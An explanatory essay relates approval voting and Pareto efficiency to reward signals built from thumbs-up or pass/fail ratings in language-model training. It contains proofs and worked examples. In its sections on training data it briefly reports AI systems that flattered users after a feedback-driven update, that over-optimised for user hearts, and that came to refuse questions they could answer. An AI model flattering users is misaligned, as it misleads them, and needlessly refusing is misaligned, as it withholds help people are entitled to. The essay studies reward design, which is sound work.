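# Approval Voting, Pareto Efficiency and Reward Signals Built from Rater Approvals

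## Approval votes, binary ratings and reward signals

Approval voting is an election method in which each voter approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Companies that train AI language models collect similar judgements. A person reads a model's answer and presses thumbs up or thumbs down, or a second model reads it and returns "pass" or "fail". The developer turns these judgements into a reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to increase. However, approval voting can elect an option even when every voter prefers the same alternative. If the same thing can happen with model outputs, yes-or-no judgements may make a poor reward signal.

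Suppose a user asks a model how to treat a minor burn, and the model writes two answers. Answer A recommends twenty minutes under cool running water and lists the signs that call for a doctor. Answer B recommends only the water. Three raters (people or models that judge outputs during training) approve both answers because both give sound advice, but all three prefer A. They weren't asked which answer they preferred, so the data contain only three approvals for each. The approval share, the fraction of an output's raters who approved it, is 3/3 for both answers. A developer who uses that share as the reward gives A no advantage over B.

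### Approval voting, plurality and Pareto efficiency

The standard account of approval voting is Brams and Fishburn's *Approval Voting* (1978), which compares it with other systems that use a single ballot and no ranking. A voter gives each candidate one vote or none, so with m candidates there are 2^m possible ballots. Approving everybody has the same effect as approving nobody, so 2^m − 1 ballots differ in effect, or seven for three candidates. Under plurality, each voter names one favourite, and the candidate named most often wins. A voter therefore has m + 1 choices, counting abstention, or four for three candidates.

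Brams and Fishburn illustrate the difference with the 1970 race for a United States Senate seat in New York. James Buckley, a conservative, won under plurality with 39% of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37% and 24%. Brams and Fishburn thought it almost certain that a majority preferred either of them to Buckley. They cite an estimate that under approval voting Goodell, who came last, would have won with approval from about 59% of voters, against roughly 55% for each of the others. The shares add up to more than 100% because voters can approve more than one candidate. The estimate is a reconstruction, since nobody cast approval ballots in that election, but it shows how much the form of the ballot can affect the result when preferences stay the same.

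Brams and Fishburn specify no way of breaking ties. They define the outcome of a vote as the set of all candidates with the highest total. They assume that a voter who prefers *a* to *b* would rather see *a* win outright than see a tie, and would rather see a tie than see *b* win outright. Under that assumption, all three raters would prefer the outcome {A} to {A, B}, the tie between the two burn answers.

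Pareto efficiency requires a rule to respect unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers x to y, the rule must rank x above y, or at least never choose y. An output is dominated if every rater ranks it below the same alternative, as is the case for answer B. A rule can get such a pair wrong through a tie, which gives both outputs the same score, or a reversal, which gives the dominated output a higher score.

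### Picking a winner and scoring every output

A voting rule can meet the Pareto requirement for choosing a winner but fail the version for scoring all the options. Suppose three voters all rank w first, x second and y third. Under plurality, w gets three votes and x and y get none. The rule elects w, every voter's favorite, but it ties x and y even though every voter prefers x. The tie doesn't affect who wins an election, but a developer who uses the totals as rewards can't ignore it, because training may use the score of every output the model produces.

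*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes several differences between elections and reward learning in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter submits a ballot covering all of them. In RLHF the possible outputs are unlimited, each rater sees a small sample of them, and only a few raters see each output. The result also differs, because reward learning produces a function that can score any output, including outputs generated after the ratings were collected.

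Dai and Fleisig therefore restate unanimity in terms of scores. They describe an output as a list of features, a, and a rater i as a list of weights, θᵢ, one for each feature. The rater's own valuation of the output is the weighted sum ⟨θᵢ, a⟩. A scoring function f is unanimous if, whenever

⟨θᵢ, a⟩ − ⟨θᵢ, a′⟩ > 0 for every rater i,

it is also true that

f(a) − f(a′) > 0.

They allow a version with a small margin ε in place of zero, for cases where tiny preferences do not matter. They have comparison data in mind, but the condition depends only on the raters' preferences and the final scores, so it also applies to approvals. With approval share as f, the burn answers tie, since f(A) − f(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, and this violates the strict inequality. The condition also covers outputs that nobody rated and raters whom nobody asked, which is much more than a voting rule has to cover.

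### How judgements become a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The developer has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them using the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI draws these signals from several sources, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

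For the general case, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls the model in training the policy and the version it starts from the reference model. For each prompt x, the policy assigns a probability to every response y. The training objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. People cannot read every response the policy produces during training, so the developer collects judgements on a sample and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is a function r(x, y) that returns a number for any prompt and response. Training then raises the expected value of that number, minus the penalty.

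Some pipelines have no separate reward model. When the rater is a language model, the developer can call it on each new response and use its rating directly as the reward. This removes one step where information about preferences could be lost, but the rater must still give its rating in whatever form the pipeline accepts.

### Approving an output and comparing two

An approval is an absolute judgement, in which the rater looks at one output and decides whether it is good enough. A rater's approval bar is the quality level above which they approve. In a comparison, the rater looks at two outputs and says which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe comparisons as the typical data for fitting reward models, and most of the theory concerns them.

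The usual model for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt would change none of the predictions. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether either response is good. A model of approvals sets the probability of a thumbs up for y at σ(u(y)), where u is the score being estimated. This probability depends on the level of y's score and involves no second response.

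Each format therefore discards some information. If the three raters compared the two burn answers, A would win 3–0, which records their shared preference. But the slightly less dangerous of two dangerous answers would also win 3–0, so these scores don't show which pair is sound. Approvals do, because each sound answer gets 3/3 and each dangerous one gets 0/3, but they don't show which answer in each pair the raters prefer.

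Approvals lose no ranking information when raters have no preference between two responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to name the topic of a short passage about early colour film. Two responses are both correct, yet a training method that relies on comparisons treats one as better and widens the gap between their rewards. The paper's proposed method judges each response in absolute terms and puts both in the positive group. A tie is the right result here but the wrong one in the burn case, where the raters do have a preference, and the approval counts are the same in both cases.

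A finer absolute scale recovers part of the information that a yes-or-no judgment discards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models with a judge that gave either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10, and counted how often responses to the same question received equal rewards. Ratings produced fewer of these ties in all eight settings. The policies trained on ratings scored higher on average in 10 of 16 matched tests, and in seven of eight with the stronger of the two judges. The advantage disappeared with the weaker judge, which suggests that finer scores help mainly when the judge can make finer distinctions reliably.

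### Where yes-or-no judgements feed training

User reactions are the most familiar source of approval data. OpenAI reported that its update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI judged that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift in the model's behavior.

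Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how they trained a policy at Meta using user reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a message, and they do so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers used a million labelled examples to fit a reward model that predicts the probability of a heart. They then trained a policy against it, together with a safety model and a helpfulness model fitted to comparisons by expert annotators. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0.1 on hearts, the rate of hearts in live use rose by 9.7%. Raising the weight on hearts to 0.3 increased the gain to 28% but lowered helpfulness scores more. Optimising too strongly for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

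These hearts correspond only loosely to approval ballots, because a missing heart counts as a zero in the data even though most users who leave none have expressed no opinion. Meta used such signals more cautiously for its social chat characters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) fitted a classifier to users' thumbs up but used it only to select examples for further training, because the signal remained noisy after heavy filtering. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. The company behind the code editor Cursor relies on users more directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion, which is much closer to a true yes or no.

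Pass-or-fail checklists are a second source. The developer writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and a model judge marks each one true or false. In the common form that Zhang and colleagues describe, the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total of the positive weights. If a checklist has three equally weighted criteria and a response meets two, the reward is 2/3. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a checklist reward for a system that writes long research reports. The judge at first chose from three verdicts, including "partially satisfied". Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on that middle verdict. To remove this noise, the developers converted the three levels into two before weighting them into the reward.

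Scoring a response with a checklist is like holding an election with criteria in place of voters. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward, so the total may not show which criteria were met. A checklist can also miss a unanimous preference, because two responses can pass exactly the same criteria while everyone who reads them prefers one. How much this matters depends on the task. For its MAI-Thinking-1 model, Microsoft AI (2026) combined executable software tests and rule-based checks with AI judges. A tie between two programs that pass their tests loses little if passing is all that is required, but it loses more if people have to read and maintain the code.

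Panels of model judges come closest to an actual approval vote. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with seven to eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted it if the estimate exceeded a threshold, which served as the judge's approval bar. At a strict setting, one judge accepted only estimates above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had put at 0.96, just as it would have rejected an answer it had put at 0.30.

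In some of Yue and Vance's runs, five judges voted, and the answer passed if at least three accepted it. This majority rule discards more information than approval share does, since a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote both give a reward of 1. The panel also failed to fix the fault that the study examined. The judges shared a doubt about the capitals of former states, and the two models trained on the panel's verdicts came to refuse to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of this kind that they had known. A better way of counting the votes would not have helped much, because the judges made the same mistake.

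Such panels are new as a training reward. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues wrote *Judging the Judges* (2026), they knew of panels being used only for evaluation. They used two judges that gave graded ratings, and training on a plain average of the two produced a worse model than training on the better judge's ratings alone.

### Where a unanimous preference can disappear

In the simplest arrangement, every rater judges every output, and the reward is the share of raters who approve. If all raters prefer answer A to answer B, a rater whose approval threshold lies below both answers still approves both. A therefore earns a higher reward than B only if at least one rater approves A but not B. If the two tie, the policy may go on producing B about as often as before in training, or it may change for other reasons.

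In real pipelines, different raters usually judge different answers. If A goes to strict raters and B to lenient ones, B can score higher. A fitted reward model also scores each answer partly from the ratings of other answers, so it can score either of two tied answers higher.

Even if a pipeline preserved every unanimous preference, the raters' preferences might not be worth following. A small group of users tried the April 2025 version of GPT-4o before its release and seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on their reactions and later called that decision a mistake.

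## How approval voting can elect an option that every voter ranks below another

The two burn answers tied because all three raters approved both. In an election, a tie of this kind can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives an example from his 1988 paper with Maoz, in which three voters each approve their top three of four candidates.

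| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, a, b, d | c, a, b |
| 3 | d, a, b, c | d, a, b |

Candidates a and b receive three approvals each, c receives two and d receives one. If a coin toss breaks the tie, b wins half the time, yet all three voters prefer a to b. Candidate a would also beat both c and d head-to-head, by two votes to one. Approval voting is one of only three procedures, out of the 17 in Felsenthal's survey, that can elect a dominated candidate. Felsenthal thinks this fault should disqualify a procedure.

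Candidates a and b tie because each voter approves both or neither. If voter 2 had approved only c and a, then a would have won with three approvals to b's two. Felsenthal doesn't work through the other possibilities. Each voter can approve their top one, two or three candidates, which makes 27 combinations of ballots. Candidates a and b tie when voter 1 approves two or three candidates and voters 2 and 3 each approve either one or three, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In seven of them b shares first place, and in the eighth c wins alone. In the other 19 combinations a finishes ahead of b.

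### Why sincere ballots allow ties but not reversals

Brams and Sanver (2005) prove in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* that the same limit applies whenever voters cast sincere ballots. A ballot is sincere if, for each option the voter approves, they also approve every option they rank above it. All the ballots in the table are sincere.

Suppose every voter prefers x to y, and no candidate has more approvals than y. Every voter who approved y must also have approved x, because that voter ranks x higher and the ballot has no gaps. So x has at least as many approvals as y. Since no candidate has more than y, the two tie. A dominated candidate can therefore share first place but can never win alone.

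Brams and Sanver also show that such a tie always includes at least one candidate who isn't dominated. One such candidate is any voter's favorite among those whom everybody prefers to y. If everybody preferred some z to that candidate, everybody would also prefer z to y, so that candidate couldn't be the voter's favorite in the group.

Brams and Sanver illustrate the result with seven voters. Three rank the candidates a, b, c, d, two rank them b, c, a, d, and two rank them d, b, c, a. All seven prefer b to c. Brams and Sanver then work out which sincere ballots would help c most. Voters who rank c last approve only their favourite, and everyone else approves c and all the candidates they rank above it. Nobody ranks c last, so all seven approve both b and c. These two get seven approvals each, a gets three and d gets two. No other set of sincere ballots would give c a better margin over any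 rival, so c can at best tie with b.

Brams and Sanver state their result for winners, but the argument extends to any pair of options. Some voters approve both x and y, some approve neither, some approve only x and some only y. Those who approve both add the same amount to each total, and those who approve neither add nothing. Therefore

approvals of x − approvals of y = (voters who approve only x) − (voters who approve only y).

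If every voter prefers x to y and votes sincerely, nobody approves y without also approving x, so x gets at least as many approvals as y. The two tie exactly when every voter approves both or neither. This holds whether x and y are poor, low-scoring outputs or good, high-scoring ones.

Ties arise more easily among raters than among voters. Brams and Sanver assume that voters always approve their favourite and never approve their last choice, since a voter who cares about the result can't gain by doing otherwise. It follows from one of their lemmas that if everybody prefers x to y, and at least one voter ranks x first and y last, y can't even share first place. With only two candidates, every voter ranks x first and y last, so x wins unanimously. Raters don't follow this logic. All three approved both burn answers, whereas a voter who did the same in a two-candidate race would waste the ballot.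 The proof about ties still covers these raters, because it requires only that their ballots have no gaps.

A better tie-breaking rule wouldn't solve the problem, as a small change to Felsenthal's example shows. Suppose all three voters had ranked b immediately above a, and again approved their top three. Two of them would still approve a, b and c, and the third would still approve a, b and d. The ballots would be the same as before, but a would now be the dominated candidate. Whichever of the two a rule picks from these ballots, that candidate is dominated in one of the two elections. Endriss, in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting*, gives the underlying reason, which is that with more than three candidates there are more possible rankings than possible ballots. Four candidates allow 24 rankings but only 16 ballots.

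Maurer (2007), a diploma thesis on approval voting, notes that whether approval voting meets the Pareto requirement depends on how the requirement is worded. Approval voting fails if the requirement covers everything that all voters prefer, but passes if it covers only what all the ballots show. A ballot shows a above b only when the voter approved a and not b. If every ballot did that, b would have no approvals, so b could not win. Maurer left the requirement out of his comparison of voting procedures because either wording would favour one kind of ballot. A developer who wants a model to produce the answers that raters prefer needs the stricter version, which is about preferences.

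### How a single ballot can cause a reversal

The guarantee against reversals no longer holds if voters can approve a candidate while skipping one they rank higher. Suppose voter 3 in Felsenthal's example, who ranks the candidates d, a, b, c, approves d and b but not a. Candidate b keeps three approvals, while a drops to two, tied with c. Candidate b then wins alone, although every voter prefers a to b.

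A careless rater can cause the same result with the burn answers. Two raters approve both answers. The third approves B, the shorter one, but presses thumbs down on A by mistake. A's approval share is 2/3 and B's is 3/3, so B gets the higher reward even though all three raters prefer A.

Raters can also leave gaps without pressing the wrong button. If a rater applies the same approval bar to every output, the resulting ballot is automatically sincere. But a rater may be stricter late in the day, or after reading several excellent answers. Write q(A) and q(B) for the quality the rater sees in the two answers, and t(A) and t(B) for the bar at the moment of judging each. The rater approves B but not A when q(B) ≥ t(B) and q(A) < t(A). Both can be true only if

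t(A) − t(B) > q(A) − q(B).

The bar has to rise by more than the difference in quality to reverse a preference, so small shifts in strictness can reverse only slight preferences. Larger shifts are likely when different people rate A and B.

Ties are especially vulnerable to random mistakes. Suppose each of three raters means to approve both burn answers but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, independently for each answer. The answers then tie about 75% of the time, and A and B each win about 12% of the time. Now suppose one rater's bar lies between the answers, so that without mistakes A would have three approvals and B two. With the same error rate, B beats A only about 1.3% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, and raters who tend to make the same mistakes could do worse.

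### When strategic voters skip a better option

Some voters leave gaps on purpose. Brams and Fishburn show that this never helps a voter whose preferences have at most three levels, such as "good", "acceptable" and "bad", but that it can help a voter with four. In their example, a voter ranks four candidates in the order a, b, c, d. Every other voter belongs to one of two camps. One camp likes a and b equally and dislikes c and d equally, and the other has the opposite view. The first voter doesn't know which camp is larger but expects a margin of more than one vote.

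This voter does best to approve a and c. If the first camp is larger, a and b are tied for first before this voter's ballot is counted, and the ballot breaks the tie in favor of a. If the second camp is larger, c and d are tied for first, and the ballot elects c instead of d, the voter's last choice. Approving b as well would leave a and b tied in the first case.

This result depends on voters being uncertain about how others will vote. Endriss proves that a voter who knows exactly how everyone else has voted always has a sincere ballot that does as well as any other, if a fair lottery breaks ties and the voter cares about the average value of the result. Usually the voter can make their favourite front-runner win by approving that candidate and everyone they like better.

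Endriss also describes a harder case, in which the other voters have given a voter's first and third choices nine approvals each, and the second and fourth ten each. If the voter approves the first and third, all four tie. If the voter approves only the first, the third is left out of the tie. Including the third helps only if it is better than the average of the other three. But then the second choice, which the voter prefers to the third, is better than the average of all four, and the voter can elect it outright by approving the first two.

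The guarantee fails when the voter is uncertain, because one ballot has to serve in several possible situations. Endriss gives a small example, and a variation on it fully reverses a unanimous preference. Suppose a voter values a at 100, b at 60, c at 59 and d at 0. Two other voters always vote alike. They are equally likely to rank the candidates a, b, c, d and approve the first two, or to rank them d, b, c, a and approve the first three. In either case, everyone prefers b to c. Given the first voter's ranking, only four ballots are worth considering.

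| Ballot | If the others approve a and b | If the others approve d, b and c | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a wins: 100 | b, c and d tie: 39.7 | 69.8 |
| a, b | a and b tie: 80 | b wins: 60 | 70.0 |
| a, c | a wins: 100 | c wins: 59 | 79.5 |
| a, b, c | a and b tie: 80 | b and c tie: 59.5 | 69.8 |

The voter does best by approving a and c. If the other two voters turn out to favour d, c wins with three approvals to b's two, although all three voters prefer b to c. The voter accepts that risk because c is worth only one point less than b, and leaving b off the ballot makes a win outright in the other case.

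Ballots of this kind can also persist when every voter acts strategically. In *Approval Voting: Three Examples*, De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005) construct an election with three voters and four candidates, in which two voters each choose at random between two ballots. The third voter values the candidates at 1,000, 867, 866 and 0, and their only best response is to approve the first and third but not the second. The equilibrium survives small changes in these values and several demanding tests of stability. However, the voter gains very little by being insincere, since the insincere ballot is worth about 917.4 on average and the best sincere ballot about 917.0. The example also has no pair of candidates that all the voters rank the same way, because two of the voters rank the candidates in opposite orders.

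Brams and Sanver consider such situations rare enough to leave out of their analysis. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, conclude that most strategic approval voting consists of shortening the list of approved candidates, which leaves no gap. They find strictly insincere voting in some multistage procedures. Raters have even less reason to leave gaps on purpose. A person who sees one answer at a time and doesn't know how others have judged it has little of the information these strategies require, so mistakes and shifting standards are more likely causes of gaps.

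### Plurality as a way to pick a winner and as a ranking

If every voter approves only one candidate, approval voting becomes plurality. Plurality never elects a dominated candidate when voters name their true favourites, because the winner has at least one vote and whoever cast it prefers the winner to every rival. In Felsenthal's example, plurality gives one vote each to a, c and d and none to b. *Characterization of the Pareto social choice correspondence* (2018) calls the requirement that a rule never choose a dominated option "very weak", and includes plurality among the standard rules that theorists have characterised using it.

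Strategic voting can undo this guarantee too. Suppose three voters all rank the candidates a, b, c, but each believes that only b and c can win. Under plurality they may all vote for b, who wins 3–0. Brams and Fishburn point out that voting only for a second choice can be the best strategy under plurality but never under approval voting, where a voter who approves b can also approve a and do at least as well. If all three did so, a would at least tie with b. Approval voting is therefore safer against this common kind of strategic vote, even though plurality has the better guarantee when everyone votes honestly.

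Plurality does worse when it is used to rank all the options by their totals, as in the earlier example where x and y tied at zero behind w. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) defines plurality as such a ranking, with equal ranks for equal totals.

They estimated how often such a ranking fails to preserve a unanimous preference by generating 10,000 random sets of preferences for each size of election. With three voters, plurality failed in 10.92% of elections with three options, 22.35% with four, 40.91% with five and 62.69% with six. We can check the first figure by hand. With three options, this happens only when all three voters have the same ranking. If we ignore which voter is which, three voters can be spread over the six possible rankings in 56 ways, and they all agree in six of these, or about 10.7%.

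In elections with ten or more voters, the rate fell below 1%, because larger groups of random voters rarely all agree about any pair. Reward data often come from a few raters and many outputs, which is more like the small elections. Raters' preferences also aren't random. Most people would prefer a correct answer to a similar one with an error, so unanimous preferences should be more common among raters than in these simulations.

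Pandit and Cutrone also tested anti-plurality, in which each voter approves every option except their least favourite, as the voters in Felsenthal's example do. With three voters, it violated unanimous preferences almost exactly as often as plurality, from 10.92% of elections with three options to 61.96% with six. This happens because short lists of approvals produce ties among the options nobody approves, while long lists produce ties among those everybody approves. Approvals from strict raters therefore tend not to distinguish between weaker outputs, and approvals from lenient raters tend not to distinguish between better ones.

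## When the failure disappears, and how serious it is otherwise

A dominated option can't tie with a better one if voters are indifferent among the options they approve and among the options they reject. Such preferences are called dichotomous.

Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, study approval voting among voters of this kind. Most earlier theory treated approval voting as a way to choose winners, but they use it to rank all the options by number of approvals. They compare it to an opinion poll in which people sort options into "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" and nobody has to act on the result. Developers do something similar when they collect ratings.

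### Why only approval counting meets four conditions

Maniquet and Mongin assume at least two voters and three options. A rule takes the voters' two-level preferences and returns one ranking, which may contain ties. They impose four conditions on it:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y, and not on anyone's view of other options.
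- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter holds which preference.
- Pareto indifference: if every voter is indifferent between x and y, the rule ties them.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.

They prove that counting approvals is the only rule that meets all four. It also meets strict Pareto, which requires x to rank above y whenever at least one voter prefers x and nobody prefers y.

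When preferences have only two levels, approval counting meets both Pareto conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, then everyone approves x and nobody approves y, so x wins by the largest possible margin. If only some voters prefer x and nobody prefers y, then everyone who approves y also approves x, and at least one voter approves x but not y, so x has more approvals.

The proof that no other rule works has three steps. The first shows that the rule can't depend on the options' names. Suppose each voter ranks z against w exactly as they rank x against y. If every voter also puts z in the same group as x, and w in the same group as y, then Pareto indifference ties x with z and y with w, so the rule must rank z against w as it ranks x against y. By independence, it must do so in every other election with the same preferences on these pairs.

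The second step is to show that if one voter prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x must rank above y. Suppose one voter's preference weren't enough. Take two voters who approve x but not y, while everyone else is indifferent between them. Add an option z that the first voter rejects, the second approves, and everyone else puts in the same group as x and y. Only the first voter prefers x to z, so z ranks at least as high as x. Only the second prefers z to y, so y ranks at least as high as z. Therefore y ranks at least as high as x, which means two voters aren't enough to lift x above y. Repeating the argument, adding one voter each time, shows that even the whole electorate isn't enough, which contradicts weak Pareto.

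Finally, suppose as many voters approve only x as approve only y. If these two groups exchange preferences, anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same. But the exchange has the same effect as swapping the names of x and y, so the ranking must also flip. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. If more voters approve only x, the extra supporters break the tie in its favour. The options are therefore ranked by number of approvals.

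Other rules become possible if we drop a condition. Without Pareto indifference, a rule could add a fixed bonus to each option's count, provided the bonus is at least one less than the number of voters. A developer who adds a few points for brevity uses such a rule, which favours the shorter of two answers even when every rater is indifferent between them. Without independence, a rule could give each voter a single vote, divided equally among the options they approve.

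Maniquet and Mongin also note that, with two-level preferences, counting approvals gives the same ranking as a majority vote on each pair, so asking raters to compare outputs would add nothing. Brams and Fishburn had already shown that, with such preferences, approval voting is the only single-ballot system without rankings that is sure to elect a candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head.

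### When the group's verdict is also good or bad

Some developers reduce the approvals to a single label, such as "good" if most raters approve and "bad" otherwise. The group's verdict then has only two levels, like each rater's preference. Maniquet and Mongin's second theorem shows that, in this case, any rule satisfying independence and weak Pareto has a dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail. Anonymity excludes dictators, so the four conditions that single out approval counting cannot all hold here.

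The proof starts with the smallest group of voters whose shared preference always prevails. Such a group exists because, by weak Pareto, the whole electorate always prevails when it agrees. Suppose the smallest group has at least two members and is split into two parts. One part approves only x, the other approves x and z, and everyone outside the group approves only y. The whole group prefers x to y, so x ranks above y. If z also ranks above y, the part that approves z has prevailed without support from anyone else. Otherwise, x ranks above z, and the part that approves only x has prevailed without support from anyone else. Maniquet and Mongin show that a group that prevails once in this way always prevails. Whichever part prevailed would then be a smaller group with the same power, so the smallest group must be a single voter.

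Suppose all nine raters approve x and eight of them approve y. The approval shares are 9/9 and 8/9, but a majority label marks both outputs "good". The ninth rater prefers x and the other eight are indifferent, so strict Pareto requires x to score higher. The label loses the ninth rater's preference, although no rater prefers y. If only five raters had approved y, both outputs would still be labelled "good", and the label would lose four raters' preferences.

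Moving the cut-off wouldn't solve this. Suppose one rater approves x and y, another approves only x, and both reject z. Strict Pareto requires x to rank above y and y above z. Two labels are too few for these three levels, but the approval counts of two, one and zero are enough. By the same reasoning, nine raters can require ten levels, which is how many different approval counts they can produce.

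Majority labels satisfy weak Pareto when raters have two-level preferences, because a unanimous preference means one output gets nine approvals and the other gets none. They fail independence, though this matters less for ratings. Suppose one rater prefers x to y and the other eight are indifferent. If all eight approve both, both outputs are "good". If four approve both and four reject both, x has five approvals and y has four, so only x is "good". This difference violates independence because each rater ranks x against y the same way in both cases. But a developer has good reason to distinguish an output that everyone approves from one that about half the raters reject.

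The loss is greater when raters have finer preferences. If all nine prefer x to y, and x has nine approvals to y's five, the approval share reflects their preference, but the majority label is "good" for both. One wrong vote doesn't affect the label when eight or nine raters approve. Near the cut-off, the label magnifies the mistake, since one wrong vote can change five approvals to four, which lowers the approval share by 1/9 but changes the label from "good" to "bad".

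### Do raters have two-level preferences?

We can't tell from yes-or-no answers whether a rater has only two levels of preference. As Maniquet and Mongin point out, someone who distinguishes many levels can still divide the options into two groups when asked to. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, call two-level preferences a "critical and controversial assumption" in Brams and Fishburn's case for approval voting.

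The assumption is most plausible for factual checks. If a user asks what year a treaty was signed, any year the model gives is either right or wrong, and a rater who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one correct answer to another. But the model can also answer "I don't know". Most people would presumably rank that below a correct answer and above a false one, which makes three levels of preference.

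The usual reward for such questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so admitting ignorance scores the same as a false answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that this encourages guessing, because abstaining always earns 0 while at least one possible guess has some chance of earning 1. *TruthRL* (2025) separates the three cases by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer.

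*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) keeps two reward levels but gives 1 to both correct answers and expressions of uncertainty, so admitting ignorance no longer scores the same as a false answer but does score the same as a correct one. After training with this reward, the model Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a harder science test. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Adding a third level has risks too. *KARL* (2026) found that a fixed three-level reward could push a model into an "abstention trap", where it learned to decline before it had explored correct answers.

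Raters can together produce three levels of approval if they disagree about how good an answer must be to approve it. Suppose nine raters all approve the correct answer and reject the false one, and six of them also approve "I don't know". The correct answer, "I don't know" and the false answer then get approval shares of 1, 2/3 and 0, which match the order all nine raters prefer. If the guidelines told every rater to treat "I don't know" the same way, two of the three answers would tie.

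Votes on pairs of answers give some indirect evidence about how preferences vary with the task. On public comparison sites, users see answers from two models and can pick a winner or declare a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, had a language model rate the subjectivity of 3,000 questions from such sites. Draws were 1.35 times as likely for the most objective questions, and the most subjective questions were more likely to produce a winner. This fits the idea that people make fewer distinctions when checking facts. However, a winner on a factual question may only mean that the other answer was wrong, and two-level preferences would produce the same result.

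The evidence on essays and other creative tasks is clearer. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,794 votes on subjective questions, leaving out those where users had called both answers bad. Users named a winner in 78.8% of cases. Two annotators checked 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them. If that sample is representative, at least 70% of the pairs had a winner even though both answers were acceptable. The users may have had higher standards than the annotators, but 70% is high enough to suggest that many users preferred one good answer to another.

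A Pareto failure also requires every rater to share the preference, and tastes in writing often differ. Jia and colleagues found that some users preferred long, detailed responses and others short, direct ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested preferences between pieces of writing after removing differences in objective quality. Standard reward models picked the preferred piece only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, although models that reasoned before judging reached 81.8%. Developers who collect approvals may therefore lose little on matters of taste, because raters disagree about them and a standard reward model would predict those preferences poorly anyway. The risk is greater for differences that everyone values, such as the list of warning signs in the better burn answer.

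### How serious is a tie?

Felsenthal calls this fault a "cardinal sin" and would disqualify approval voting for it, however rarely it happens. He applies the same standard to three other faults, and judges most of the rest partly by how likely they are. He believes there is wide agreement about the cardinal sins, though he grants that judging severity is largely subjective. The two procedures he prefers require voters to rank every candidate, which is reasonable for a short ballot but impossible for the unlimited outputs of a language model.

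The economist Thomas Schelling took a more relaxed view of Pareto failures in general. Zeckhauser's *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (1973) quotes a comment Schelling sent him in July 1972: "Small departures are of small interest, large departures are of large interest." Schelling thought a failure means only that the outcome could be improved, and its importance depends on the size of the possible improvement.

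An example in Zeckhauser's paper, which isn't about approval voting, shows how to measure a departure from Pareto efficiency. One voter values options A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. If the rule picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, each voter's expected value is 0.5. Both would do better with B, which is worth 0.9 to each. If they valued B at 0.51 instead, it would still be better for both, but only by 0.01. By Felsenthal's standard, the two cases are equally serious, while by Schelling's the first is much more serious.

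By Schelling's standard, how much a tie between approved outputs matters depends on how strict the raters are. Suppose a rater scores quality from 0 to 10 and approves everything at 8 or above. Two approved answers can differ by at most 2 points, while two rejected answers can differ by almost 8. If the rater instead approves everything at 3 or above, approved answers can differ by as much as 7. These points measure only what raters notice, and a rater may see leaving out the warning signs as a small fault when it matters a great deal to someone with a serious burn.

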